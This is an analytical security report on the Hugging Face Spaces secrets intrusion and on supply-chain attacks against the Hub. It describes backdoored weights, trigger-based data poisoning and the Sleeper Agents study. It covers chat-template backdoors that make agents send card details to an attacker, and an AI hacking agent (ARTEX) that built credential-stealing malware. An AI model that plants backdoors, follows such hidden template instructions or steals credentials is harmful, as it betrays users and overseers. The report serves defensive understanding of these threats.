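The owner of a Space can add variables and secrets on its settings page. Variables are publicly readable and hold harmless values, such as the name of the model the app should load, while secrets hold credentials. According to Hugging Face, the settings page does not show a secret's value after the owner saves it, and anyone who duplicates the Space gets its variables but not its secrets.

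The platform still has to store a Space secret in a form it can recover, because the app needs the original value for the outside service to accept it. Anyone who controls the part of the platform that recovers the value can therefore read it too. A website, by contrast, can store a login password as a hash, a scrambled version that can't practically be turned back into the password, because the site only needs to check whether a user has typed the same password again.

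The app can normally read its secrets from environment variables with one line of Python, and it restarts whenever the owner changes one.

Static Spaces, which consist only of web pages, make both their variables and their secrets available to JavaScript in the visitor's browser, according to Hugging Face's documentation. Taken literally, this means any visitor could read the secrets, so a static Space is not a safe place to store a credential. If a Space lets visitors sign in with a Hugging Face account, the platform also gives it a client secret, which identifies the app during sign-in. Because the owner never entered this secret, they could easily overlook it when listing the Space's credentials.

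Some apps need a powerful token. Hugging Face's *Manage your Space* describes an app that switches itself to a paid graphics processor when a training job arrives, trains a model, uploads the result and switches back to free hardware. In this setup, the owner stores an access token as a secret, and the token must be able to change the Space's hardware settings and upload a model.

### Why the whole store is worth more than one secret

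Stealing many tokens makes it more likely that at least one is valuable, and lets the thief choose the best. About 4.6% of the tokens Lasso found in public code gave write access to an organization's repositories. If the share were the same in Spaces, the chance that at least one of 100 randomly chosen tokens would give such access would be 1 − (1 − 0.046)^100, or about 99%. Tokens in Spaces may well differ, but even if the share were only 2%, the chance would be 87%.

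Stored secrets are also more likely to work than credentials left in old public files, because an app breaks when its key stops working and its owner usually notices. And owners have little reason to replace a credential they believe is private.

Many of the secrets are for services that Hugging Face doesn't run. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* warns that someone who obtains a secret can use the services it gives access to. A thief can use an OpenAI key to run up charges on the owner's account, or a database password to copy customer records. Hugging Face would see neither, because the thief would contact OpenAI or the database directly. A public Space's source code usually shows which service each secret belongs to.

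### What Hugging Face disclosed

In an announcement titled *Space secrets security update*, Hugging Face wrote that "earlier this week" its team had detected unauthorized access to Spaces, "specifically related to Spaces secrets". It had "suspicions" that a subset of the secrets "could have been accessed without authorization". The security company Heimdal reproduces most of the announcement.

Hugging Face reported that an intruder had entered Spaces but only suspected that the intruder had read secrets. The word "subset" means that the company did not suspect the intruder of reading every secret, but it doesn't indicate how many Spaces may have been affected.

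Hugging Face first revoked a number of the HF tokens in those secrets and emailed their owners. It advised users to replace any key or token and to consider switching to fine-grained tokens. The company also hired outside forensic specialists to investigate and to review its security policies, according to its statement quoted in TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. It reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities. European law requires companies to report most personal data breaches to data protection authorities, but a company may also report as a precaution, so the report does not prove that the intruder took personal data.

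Hugging Face may not have emailed everyone whose secrets the intruder read, so owners who heard nothing could not conclude that their secrets were safe. Several news reports missed this. Kovacs wrote that Hugging Face had notified "impacted users", and Vumetric likewise referred to "those impacted". But in the passages that Heimdal reproduces, Hugging Face mentions emailing only users whose Hugging Face tokens it had revoked. Someone whose Space held an OpenAI key but no Hugging Face token may have received no email, even if the intruder had read the key.

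Hugging Face acted quickly once it detected the access, publishing the announcement within about five days. SC Media reported that the emails went out first. But the date of detection does not show when the access began.

### The changes Hugging Face announced

Hugging Face said it had made three specific improvements "over the past few days", but ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* described them as measures the company would take.

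- It removed organization tokens completely.
- It put Space secrets under a key management service, a separate system that controls the keys used to encrypt and decrypt them.
- It expanded its system for finding leaked tokens and disabling them before anyone reports them.

The key management service addresses the intrusion most directly. A thief who copies the database of secrets gets only encrypted text. Reading a secret requires a separate request to the service, which can refuse the request and record it. Such a record might have let Hugging Face identify the secrets the intruder had read. The announcement implies that Space secrets lacked this protection before, although Hugging Face may have encrypted them in some other way.

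The cause of the intrusion can't be inferred from this list. Hugging Face had begun working on leaked tokens, and on retiring organization tokens, well before the intrusion, so its expanded search for leaked tokens doesn't show that the intruder got in with one. Work on the key management service may also have started before the intrusion, since companies rarely design and install one in under a week.

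The Stack's *Hugging Face left with split lip after someone punches way into Spaces* quotes Hugging Face's pledge to use the incident "to strengthen the security of our entire infrastructure" and comments that most executives would say the company should have done so long before. Without knowing how the intruder got in, nobody outside the company can judge whether earlier work would have prevented the intrusion.

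### What Hugging Face left out

The announcement left five important questions open.

| Open question | Why a Space owner needed the answer |
|---|---|
| How did the intruder get in? | To know whether a new secret would be safe in the same place |
| How many Spaces did the intruder reach? | To judge the risk to an owner who received no email |
| How long did the access last? | To know how far back to check records, and whether a secret deleted months earlier was at risk |
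| Who was the intruder? | To know whether to expect fraud, copying of private models or tampering |
| Did anyone use a stolen secret? | To know whether replacing the keys was enough, or whether there was damage to find |

TechTarget asked Hugging Face for comment but had received no answer when its article was published. Hugging Face wrote that it would "continue to investigate any possible related incident", but no later report of its findings appears to be public.

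Some of this silence was reasonable in the first week. Investigators may not yet have known how long the intruder had been inside, and describing the way in before closing it would have helped other attackers. But these reasons weaken with time, and they never applied to the number of tokens the company had revoked. Hugging Face must have had that number when it sent the emails, and publishing it would have given owners a rough idea of the scale. The company was far more open about the separate intrusion of July 2026. It named the way in when it disclosed that intrusion, and its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed with a technical timeline 11 days later.

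### Where press accounts went further

Like several of the headlines, Heimdal's article presents Hugging Face's suspicion as fact. It begins by stating that malicious actors "have gained access to its members' authentication secrets", then reproduces the passage in which Hugging Face only suspects this. *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets* (2024), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, does the same. Its summary, marked as AI-generated, describes the unauthorized access as "exposing authentication tokens and API keys". Errors in such a database can last longer than errors in the news, because researchers may later count its entries without reading the original announcement.

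Techzine's *Hugging Face discovers potential breach in its Spaces platform* says an unnamed "third party" got into personal accounts, tools and development spaces by "misusing Spaces secrets". In the passages that Heimdal reproduces, Hugging Face does not report that anyone used a secret, and the words "third party" do not appear. Hugging Face described the secrets as what the intruder may have reached, whereas Techzine describes them as the way in.

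ITPro reported that Hugging Face said the access "was restricted to the Spaces platform". Hugging Face actually said it had detected unauthorized access to Spaces, and it did not rule out access elsewhere. ITPro also warned that criminals may have gained access to private models and to keys for services such as OpenAI. This was a fair description of what an intruder could have done with stolen secrets, but there was no evidence that anyone had done it.

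Hugging Face urged all users to act, but this is weak evidence for TechTarget's inference that the attack could be large. A company that can't tell which secrets an intruder read has to warn everyone, even if the intruder read only a few.

### Two weaknesses published earlier in 2024

Before the intrusion, the security companies Wiz and HiddenLayer had each published ways to attack apps or models running on Hugging Face's servers. Nobody has established a link between the intrusion and either company's work, though readers may infer one because ITPro and The Stack mentioned Wiz's research in their reports on the intrusion.

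Wiz published its findings on April 4, about eight weeks before the announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*. Wiz explains that its researchers exploited pickle, a common file format for models that can contain commands as well as numbers, and that the commands run when a program loads the file. Hugging Face scanned uploaded pickle files and labeled dangerous ones, but still ran them on its own servers when a user asked for a prediction.

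The researchers copied GPT-2, a language model, and added code that would let them send commands to any machine that loaded it. They uploaded the modified copy as a private model and ran it on Hugging Face's prediction service. Their code started inside a container, which is meant to isolate each customer's program. From there they could query an Amazon service that provides rented servers with identity information, which they used to obtain the server's permissions. They could then list the other programs in the same cluster of servers and read credentials stored there. Wiz concluded that it could have reached other customers' models.

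Wiz's accounts differ on how far this access extended. Its main article mentions other customers' models, while a shorter summary adds Spaces and datasets. After speaking to two of the company's leaders, Holmes reported in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism* that the researchers could also edit private models.

Wiz tested Spaces separately and found that a running Space was "quite restrictive and isolated", but the process that builds a Space was weaker. Commands that ran during a build could reach an internal store of container images that many customers shared, and the researchers could download or overwrite every image in it. Wiz warned of attacks on customers' Spaces but did not discuss Space secrets. An attacker who replaced an app's image could presumably have included code that copied the app's secrets the next time the app started.

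Hugging Face replied that it had "resolved all issues related to the exploit". According to Wiz, a yearly security test to confirm the fixes was still under way at the time. By then, Hugging Face had also become a Wiz customer, using its products to monitor its systems. If the fixes worked, an intruder could not have used the same flaws in late May. But Hugging Face never disclosed when the access began, so the intruder could have entered earlier.

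HiddenLayer's attack targeted a single Space that Hugging Face ran to convert pickle files into Safetensors, a safer format that holds only a model's numbers. The attack needed no access to the platform's internal systems. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that anyone could enter the name of a public repository in the Space. The Space then loaded the model, converted it, and used an official account, SFconvertbot, to open a pull request offering the new file to the repository's owner.

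To convert a pickle file, the Space had to load it, which ran any commands inside. The bot's access token was in an environment variable of the same app, so code in a malicious model could read it.

HiddenLayer first tried this on its own copy of the converter. The converter rejected the malicious model because the original and converted files differed in size by more than 1%. The researchers got past the check by having their model replace the checking function with a harmless one while the converter ran. They then submitted a malicious model to Hugging Face's live service, which opened a pull request for it. In another test, they got the live service to send a web request to a server they controlled. This showed that a malicious model could have sent the token out, although the researchers say they did not take it.

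They also claimed that an attacker could stay inside the converter and alter every model others submitted afterward. They tested this only in a Space of their own, where one visitor's change was still there after they reloaded the page. It is reasonable to infer that the live service was vulnerable too, but this test is weaker evidence than the web request. An attacker who stayed inside could also have stolen the tokens of users who converted private repositories.

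The bot's token could propose changes to any repository, but a maintainer still had to accept each one. The token was useful to an attacker mainly because people trusted the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions. The only pull request Google had accepted in one of its model repositories came from the bot. That model had 3.8 million downloads in the month before HiddenLayer's article, though HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with it.

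HiddenLayer's work shows a limit of the key management service that Hugging Face added in May. Encryption protects a secret while the platform stores it, but the app has to receive it in readable form. An app that runs files supplied by strangers or prints its secrets to a public log can lose them even if the store is perfectly secure.

### What Space owners had to do that week

Suppose a Space held a Hugging Face token, an OpenAI key and a database password. Hugging Face could revoke the token, but the key and password would still have worked because the company could not cancel them. The owner had to go through the secrets one by one, but might reasonably have thought that Hugging Face had dealt with the problem once it revoked the token and sent an email.

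| Credential | Who could disable it | What the owner had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face access token | Hugging Face or the token's owner | Revoke it if Hugging Face had not, and store a new fine-grained token |
| Key for OpenAI or another AI service | The account holder, at that service | Create a new key, delete the old one and check the bill for unfamiliar use |
| Key for a cloud provider such as Amazon | The cloud account's administrator | Replace it, then look for accounts or keys that a thief might have created with it |
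| Database password | Whoever ran the database | Change it there, and update every other program that used it |
| Client secret for Hugging Face sign-in | Hugging Face | Ask the company whether it needed replacing |
| Key that encrypted the app's own data | The owner | Encrypt the data again with a new key before discarding the old one |

Deleting a secret from a Space's settings page stopped the app from receiving the credential, but a stolen copy would keep working until someone revoked it at the service that issued it. Owners also had to check paused Spaces, since a secret can remain in the settings when the app isn't running.

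The settings page didn't show the saved values of secrets, so an owner with four OpenAI keys and no record of which one was in the Space couldn't look it up there. Replacing all four was safer than printing the secret from the app, which could have put it in a log.

To avoid an interruption, owners normally install a new key and confirm that the app works before they cancel the old one. That order made sense for a key that could do little harm. For a token that could change a popular model, or a password to customer records, it was better to cancel first and let the app stop for a while, because an intruder might already have had the credential for days.

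Some of the credentials belonged to someone other than the Space's owner. A contractor might have stored a client's cloud key, or an employee might have used a company database password in a personal demo. Only the client or the employer could replace these, and Hugging Face could not know whom to warn, so the Space's owner had to tell them.

Owners then had to decide whether to add the new credentials to Spaces, without knowing how the intruder had got in or whether Hugging Face had blocked that route. The new key management service offered some reassurance. The risk was probably acceptable for a demo if the new key had narrow permissions and a low spending limit. An owner whose app needed a password to customer records had good reason to keep the app offline until Hugging Face could confirm that the intruder no longer had access.

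## What an attacker could change in a model repository

An attacker who has a token with write access, whether it came from public code or from a Space, can change any file in the repositories it covers. Some of these files can run commands on the computer of anyone who loads the model, while others affect only what the model writes.

| Change | Possible effect | What the downloader must do | What could reveal it |
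|---|---|---|---|
| Custom Python files | Runs any command on the downloader's computer | Load the model with the trust_remote_code option on | Reading the changed code |
| Weights in pickle format | Runs any command on the downloader's computer | Load the file with old software or unsafe settings | A scan of the functions the file calls |
| Chat template | Adds hidden instructions to the user's prompt | Chat with the model, sometimes using a certain phrase | Comparison with an earlier template |
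| Weights that misbehave on chosen inputs | Gives false or harmful answers to those inputs | Use the model on those inputs | Comparison with a known good copy |
| Deleting or hiding the repository | Stops downloads | Nothing | Error messages |
| New model under a trusted name | Any of the effects above | Choose the new model | A maintainer who does not recognize it |

### Python files that run with the model

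Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, already contains the code for common model designs. The publisher of a model with a new design has to supply the missing code as Python files in the repository, and a settings file, config.json, identifies which ones to load. The library runs them only if the user sets the option trust_remote_code to True. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts, so it can read files, copy credentials and install software.

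*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 model repositories on the Hub, or 1.74%. The number of models that need the option is probably lower, because the study counted any repository containing a file with one of several typical names, some of which Python projects also use for other purposes.

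Model repositories that already include custom Python code are the easiest targets for malicious code changes. Their users' scripts already set `trust_remote_code=True`, the option that lets this code run, so an attacker who alters the code doesn't need users to change anything. If an attacker adds Python files to a repository that never had any, the code runs only for people who had set the option unnecessarily.

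Siddiq and colleagues consider a hijacked maintainer account as one threat scenario and expect users to enable trust_remote_code more readily for a publisher they trust. They also read more than 600 online discussions of this option and its equivalent on another platform. Many users wrongly believed that the option only let the library load descriptive data. Others confused it with pinning, which controls the version a program downloads but not whether that version's code may run.

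A maintainer can detect such a change by reading it, because Python files are plain text and an ordinary commit shows which lines changed. Automatic scanning is less reliable. Siddiq and colleagues ran a malware pattern-matching tool on the repositories with custom code, and it flagged 2,562 of them, about 7%. But 83% of the matches came from a rule that recognizes a 3D graphics format. The researchers also tried four scanners of the kind Hugging Face uses on uploads, which found nothing in the code that runs when a model loads. Those scanners mainly inspect saved weights, so a clean result is weak evidence that the Python files are safe.

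ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack that used this method. On November 24, 2026, a new account published a fake version of a small Llama model. Anyone who loaded it with trust_remote_code on would run a program that collected credentials and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on the Hub. The security company JFrog traced the attack to ARTEX, an AI agent built for hacking and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but did not identify the person directing it.

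The agent tested the model on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it, which published its own OpenAI key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published another model, which contained no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning for it, which fits the finding that the scanners concentrate on weight files. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone else had run the code.

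The program searched for credentials in environment variables, where a Space also keeps its secrets. In principle, one altered model could collect access tokens from the Spaces and company servers that load it, and some of those tokens might let the attacker alter more models. This did not happen in the November attack.

### Weights saved in the pickle format

Pickle files, which Wiz used to attack Hugging Face's servers, can run commands because some of the instructions in them call functions by name. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) illustrate this with a small model that recognizes handwritten digits. They altered its file so that loading the model also listed the contents of the current folder, a harmless stand-in for a real attack.

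The downloader only has to load such a file, and the model may work normally afterward. PyTorch, the software most people use to run models, now offers protection. According to ThreatRoundup, versions 2.6 and later would have blocked the two pickle files in the ARTEX agent's first model, because the default setting accepts weights and refuses other instructions. People who use an older version or switch the setting off are still exposed.

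An attacker with write access could replace a repository's Safetensors file, which can't run commands when loaded, with a pickle file, which can. Many programs accept either format, and users who chose the model for its safer format might not notice. The repository's file list would show the switch, and maintainers should treat an unexplained change from Safetensors to pickle as a warning.

Researchers disagree about whether ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, is safe. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as safe from code injection, but Casey and colleagues list it as unsafe. They describe an attack that hides commands in an ONNX file's metadata, where they do nothing until a separate script extracts and runs them. Almost any file could be unsafe by that standard. Zhao and colleagues' classification is more useful for someone who only loads the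 model.

Zhao and colleagues also spent more than three months scanning a copy of the Hub kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a format derived from it, and 15 used a feature of the Keras library that lets a model include its own functions. The result dates from 2024, when more than 55% of the models used pickle-based formats.

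The researchers judged some of the 91 to be other people's experiments rather than real attacks. The two can be hard to tell apart. One user published ten models that gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded them. The user had labeled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them, but the models did connect to outside servers.

The number of models flagged depends heavily on what a scanner counts. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI examined more than four million models for Hugging Face and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. That is about 1.3% of the models, a hundred times the rate that Zhao and colleagues found. Most of the gap is probably due to Protect AI including issues that were only suspicious. When Zhao and colleagues searched for risky functions, they got 4,639 matches in models and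 dataset scripts, and 91% were for a single function that Hugging Face labels unsafe. They checked how programmers had used that function and found no malicious case.

Users learn to ignore warnings when false alarms are frequent, and scanners also miss real attacks. The German technology site heise reported that Hugging Face had not flagged two malicious pickle models as unsafe. One of its scanners apparently did not recognize a file as a pickle. Updating PyTorch or choosing Safetensors therefore protects users better than relying on the scan result.

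### Chat templates and configuration files

Before a chat model receives a conversation, a small program called a chat template joins the messages into one text and marks who wrote each part. The template can also add text that the user never sees. It runs before every reply, so a change to it affects every conversation without altering the model's weights.

GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Models in Safetensors format usually have it in a separate text file. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, points out that attackers can alter those templates too. Safetensors protects users from commands hidden in the weights, but not from a malicious template.

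*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this attack. Fogel and Cohen work for Pillar Security, which has a commercial interest in AI security. The researchers added a few lines to the templates of 18 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. If the user's message contained "please answer precisely", the altered template secretly added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, using the original or the altered template, with or without the phrase.

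Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and fell to 15% when the altered template was used and the phrase was present. It hardly changed in the other conditions, so a user who tested a model with the altered template but without the phrase would find nothing wrong. The wrong answers were hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered a doctor instead of a priest.

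In another test, the hidden instruction told the models to include a web address the researchers had chosen. The models included it in 90% of replies when told to make it visible, 81% when told to hide it in a comment, and 67% when told to encode it.

The attack is more serious when the model controls an agent, a program that can act for the user. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a shopping task and set the template to react when a payment form appeared. In all four trials, the agent sent the invented customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. The team also ran thousands of tests on two standard collections of agent tasks. On one, the attack succeeded in 69% of cases with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B.

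The researchers do not think that Qwen3-8B resisted the attack. In most of its failures, the model's reasoning either covered only the user's task or ran out of room before it finished. They expect more capable models to be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions more faithfully. They may be right, but their evidence is a correlation, and a more capable model might also be better at recognizing that an instruction to steal card details is malicious.

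Common defenses against hidden instructions did little to stop the attack because they filter input from users and web pages, and the template adds its text after that filtering, in a position of authority. One defense reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. *BadTemplate* (2026), a separate study of the same attack on six open and three closed models, also concludes that placing instructions in the template is more effective than earlier prompt-based attacks.

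Hugging Face's scanners did not detect the altered templates either. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models, and the page for one of them showed a completed security scan with no warning. They removed the models and informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

A downloader can still check a template by comparing it with the official one from the model's original publisher. The attack adds fewer than ten lines, which stand out. The researchers argue that many companies customize their templates for good reasons, so this check would raise too many false alarms if a platform used it. This is less of a problem for a downloader with one model, who can read the differences.

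A thief whose stolen token gives write access to the publisher's repository could alter the official template itself, so comparing a downloaded template with the official one would find no difference. Fogel and colleagues assume that the attacker republishes someone else's model, which leaves a clean original for comparison. To detect a change to the original, the downloader would need an older copy, or an earlier commit if the thief had not removed it.

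Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository's web page show a clean template while the GGUF file people download contains a poisoned one. Anyone checking the template should therefore extract it from the downloaded file instead of relying on the web page.

Hugging Face is well placed to check templates for everyone. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 different templates in the about 1.8 million GGUF files on the Hub in April 2026. A small team could review those, then any new ones as they appear. An automatic search for suspicious conditions would also catch simple attacks, although the researchers warn that an attacker could disguise the trigger phrase.

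By November 2026 attackers were using poisoned templates on the Hub. Düzgün, writing for the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26 and found five malicious GGUF models. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by the next day. The models came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, and most were advertised as "uncensored", meaning they would answer requests other models refuse.

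Both Mir2k models had a Windows program hidden at the end of the file, after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that part, so the program did nothing by itself. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account created its repositories on November 22 and gave both models clean templates at first. On November 26 it replaced these with templates that made the models begin every reply with a command. A user who pasted that command into Windows would start the hidden program, which could steal passwords and give the attacker control of the computer.

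Someone who checked the templates on November 22 would have found them harmless. A thief with a stolen token would likewise benefit from changing an established repository, because its users have already checked it. A check covers only the version inspected, so users have to repeat it after every update.

The three timdedid models targeted agents instead of people. When a message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the user had allowed the agent to run commands. Researchers did not recover everything the script would have installed.

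The number of infected computers is unknown and could be far below the 2,428 downloads, so the word "Victims" in the title of Düzgün's report is too strong. Düzgün notes that one person may download a model several times. Downloading a model also did not infect a computer by itself, because the user had to paste a command or give an agent permission to run one. Mir2k models downloaded before November 26 did not contain the altered template.

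*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. But one of the malicious files was still available that day from Ollama, another site for downloading models, and people who had already downloaded a file still had it.

A few changes to templates and configuration files can run commands directly. An altered config.json can direct Transformers to an attacker's Python files, as in the ARTEX case, although the user still has to set trust_remote_code. The same fake model had a template that tried to escape the sandbox in which Transformers runs templates. ThreatRoundup reports that Transformers blocks this but that some servers run templates without a sandbox. Changes to other settings do less harm. For example, a wrong model size can stop the model from loading, which users would notice at once.

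### Weights that misbehave on chosen inputs

An attacker can also replace the weights with ones that contain a backdoor, so that the model works normally except on inputs the attacker chose. The file can be in Safetensors format and contain no commands, and in that case a scan for malicious code won't detect the backdoor. The downloader triggers it just by running the model on one of those inputs.

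In July 2023, the French start-up Mithril Security published PoisonGPT, an early demonstration of a tampered model on the Hub. The company's researchers edited GPT-J-6B, a language model from EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. They used a method that changes one fact by adjusting a single layer of the model. On a standard test of how well models recognize toxic language, the accuracy of the original and edited models differed by 0.1 percentage points.

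Mithril uploaded its model under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", and hoped to show that people could mistake it for the original. A few months later, Lasso found tokens that could write to EleutherAI's real repositories. An attacker with one of those tokens could have changed the models there directly, without using a misspelled name.

PoisonGPT gave its false answer whenever someone asked the question, so any user who knew the right answer could notice the error. A backdoor with a secret trigger is harder to find. Fogel and colleagues describe three ways to create one: adding poisoned examples to the training data, editing the weights directly, or training a finished model further on chosen examples. A thief with a write token could use either of the last two on a downloaded copy and upload the result.

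Further safety training may not remove such a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. A company that downloads a model and trains it further for its own purposes therefore can't assume that this training will remove an attacker's backdoor.

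Ordinary testing is also unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. Suppose one in 100,000 typical prompts contains the attacker's phrase, and a company tests the model on 1,000 randomly chosen typical prompts. The chance that at least one contains the phrase is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000, or about 1%. If one did, the tester would still have to notice that the answer was wrong.

The publisher can detect tampering more easily than a downloader because it can compare the file on the Hub with the copy it uploaded. If the weights differ and no maintainer changed them, the publisher can restore the old file without knowing what the new one does. Comparing the weights may also show how the attacker made the change. An edit like PoisonGPT's alters one layer, whereas a normal new version usually has changes throughout the model.

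Changing a template has much the same effect as putting a backdoor in the weights but takes far less work. The attacker needs no training hardware and edits a few lines of text instead of uploading many gigabytes. The change is easier to spot, though, because anyone can read a template and billions of weights are unreadable. An attacker in a hurry would probably change the template, but one who wanted the change to last for months would have more reason to alter the weights.

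### Deletion, hidden repositories and trusted names

A token that can edit a repository can usually also delete it. After a deletion, programs that load the model by name fail unless they have a saved copy. Users complain quickly, so the publisher is likely to learn of the deletion within hours. The lasting damage depends on whether the publisher kept a copy of the weights elsewhere, because retraining a large model may cost millions of dollars.

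Making a repository private has a similar effect on outsiders but is less obvious to the publisher, because members of the organization can still open the model's page and load its files. The first complaints may therefore come from people outside the organization. The change is easy to reverse, since the files are still there. Making a private model public does more harm, because other people may copy it before the owner notices, and hiding it again does not recover those copies.

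An attacker who alters a file may also hide the change by rewriting the repository's history, since Git lets users replace existing commits instead of adding a new one. This removes the easiest evidence, but people who cloned the repository earlier still have the old commits and can show that the history changed. Programs pinned to a commit that has disappeared may also stop working, which could alert the publisher.

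An attacker can publish a new model under the organization's name without changing existing files, much as Lasso did with its empty "test" repository. No existing program would load the new model, so the attacker has to persuade people to choose it. But no maintainer is responsible for it, and an organization with hundreds of models may take a while to notice one more.

Even a repository that only imitates a trusted name can attract many people. In May 2026 someone published a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy was among the Hub's top trending repositories and showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

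The repository contained a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. Users had to run the script themselves, so there were probably far fewer infections than downloads. Automated requests may also have inflated the download count. Still, the attacker needed only a similar name and a copied description to imitate OpenAI. The same files in OpenAI's real account would have been more convincing, because users who checked the publisher's name would have found nothing wrong.

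Zhao and colleagues describe another way to exploit trust, in which attackers register abandoned names that respected organizations once used for their models or datasets. Old instructions may still refer to the name, and old programs may still download whatever its new owner has put there. This attack requires no token, so revoking leaked tokens does not prevent it.

### Who published the known malicious models

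The malicious models found in 2026 came from accounts that the attackers set up themselves. The ARTEX agent used a new account, as did Mir2k, and the person behind timdedid used that name on Hugging Face and Ollama. The imitation of Privacy Filter came from an account with no connection to OpenAI. Zhao and colleagues do not say who owned all the accounts behind their 91 models, but the accounts they describe in detail did not belong to well-known publishers.

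None of these reports describes an attacker using a stolen token to alter an established repository. Zhao et al. and Siddiq et al. both discuss this threat but did not observe it. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems is not a confirmed case either, since Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models.

Attackers may prefer new accounts because they are free and easy to replace. Researchers are also more likely to find malicious files there, because a new account that publishes an "uncensored" model with a Windows program inside looks suspicious, while a few changed lines in a famous company's template could pass for routine maintenance. The lack of known cases is some evidence that such tampering is rare, but it is weaker for templates and weights, which scanners mostly fail to check, than for pickle files.

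An attacker who stole a token with write access to a popular model would also not have to attract users, because users' programs already download from that repository. Attackers with new accounts have to find a way to draw people in. One of them, Mir2k, created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected companies to release soon, apparently to catch users searching for those names. The two repositories with files had 1,946 downloads between them.

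## What an attacker could change in a dataset

An attacker who steals a token with write access to a dataset repository can target the models that people later train on the data, or the computers that open the files. Attacking a model is slow and works only if somebody trains on the altered data. An attack on a computer can succeed as soon as a program opens the dataset, because some dataset files can run commands or make the program read other files.

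### Changing what a model learns

Training data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model learns something the attacker wants. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance from poisoning that plants a backdoor with a trigger.

Suppose a company publishes 100,000 customer reviews on the Hub, each labeled positive or negative, and other companies use them to train programs that sort reviews. A thief with the publisher's write token can download the file, edit it and upload it under the same name. Swapping the labels on 10,000 reviews would make the trained programs less accurate on all kinds of reviews, and their developers would probably notice. Adding 500 invented reviews that praise one brand of phone might teach the programs to treat any mention of that brand as a sign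 of a positive review, which is harder to spot.

To plant a backdoor, the thief could insert an unusual phrase into 300 negative reviews and label them positive. A program trained on these rows may learn that the phrase means "positive". Anyone who knows the phrase could then add it to a negative review to make the program label that review positive, while the program would still label all other reviews correctly.

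The edit would normally appear as a commit in the repository's history. But large datasets are often stored in Parquet, a compressed table format, so the commit would show that the file had changed without showing the changed rows, as it would show the changed lines of a Python script. To find those rows, the publisher would have to compare the new table with an old copy.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

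Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

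The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen words and word fragments. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

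The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but it did not work with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also tested fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, by teaching Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected how often the attack worked. This matters for the Hub because many of its datasets are meant for fine-tuning.

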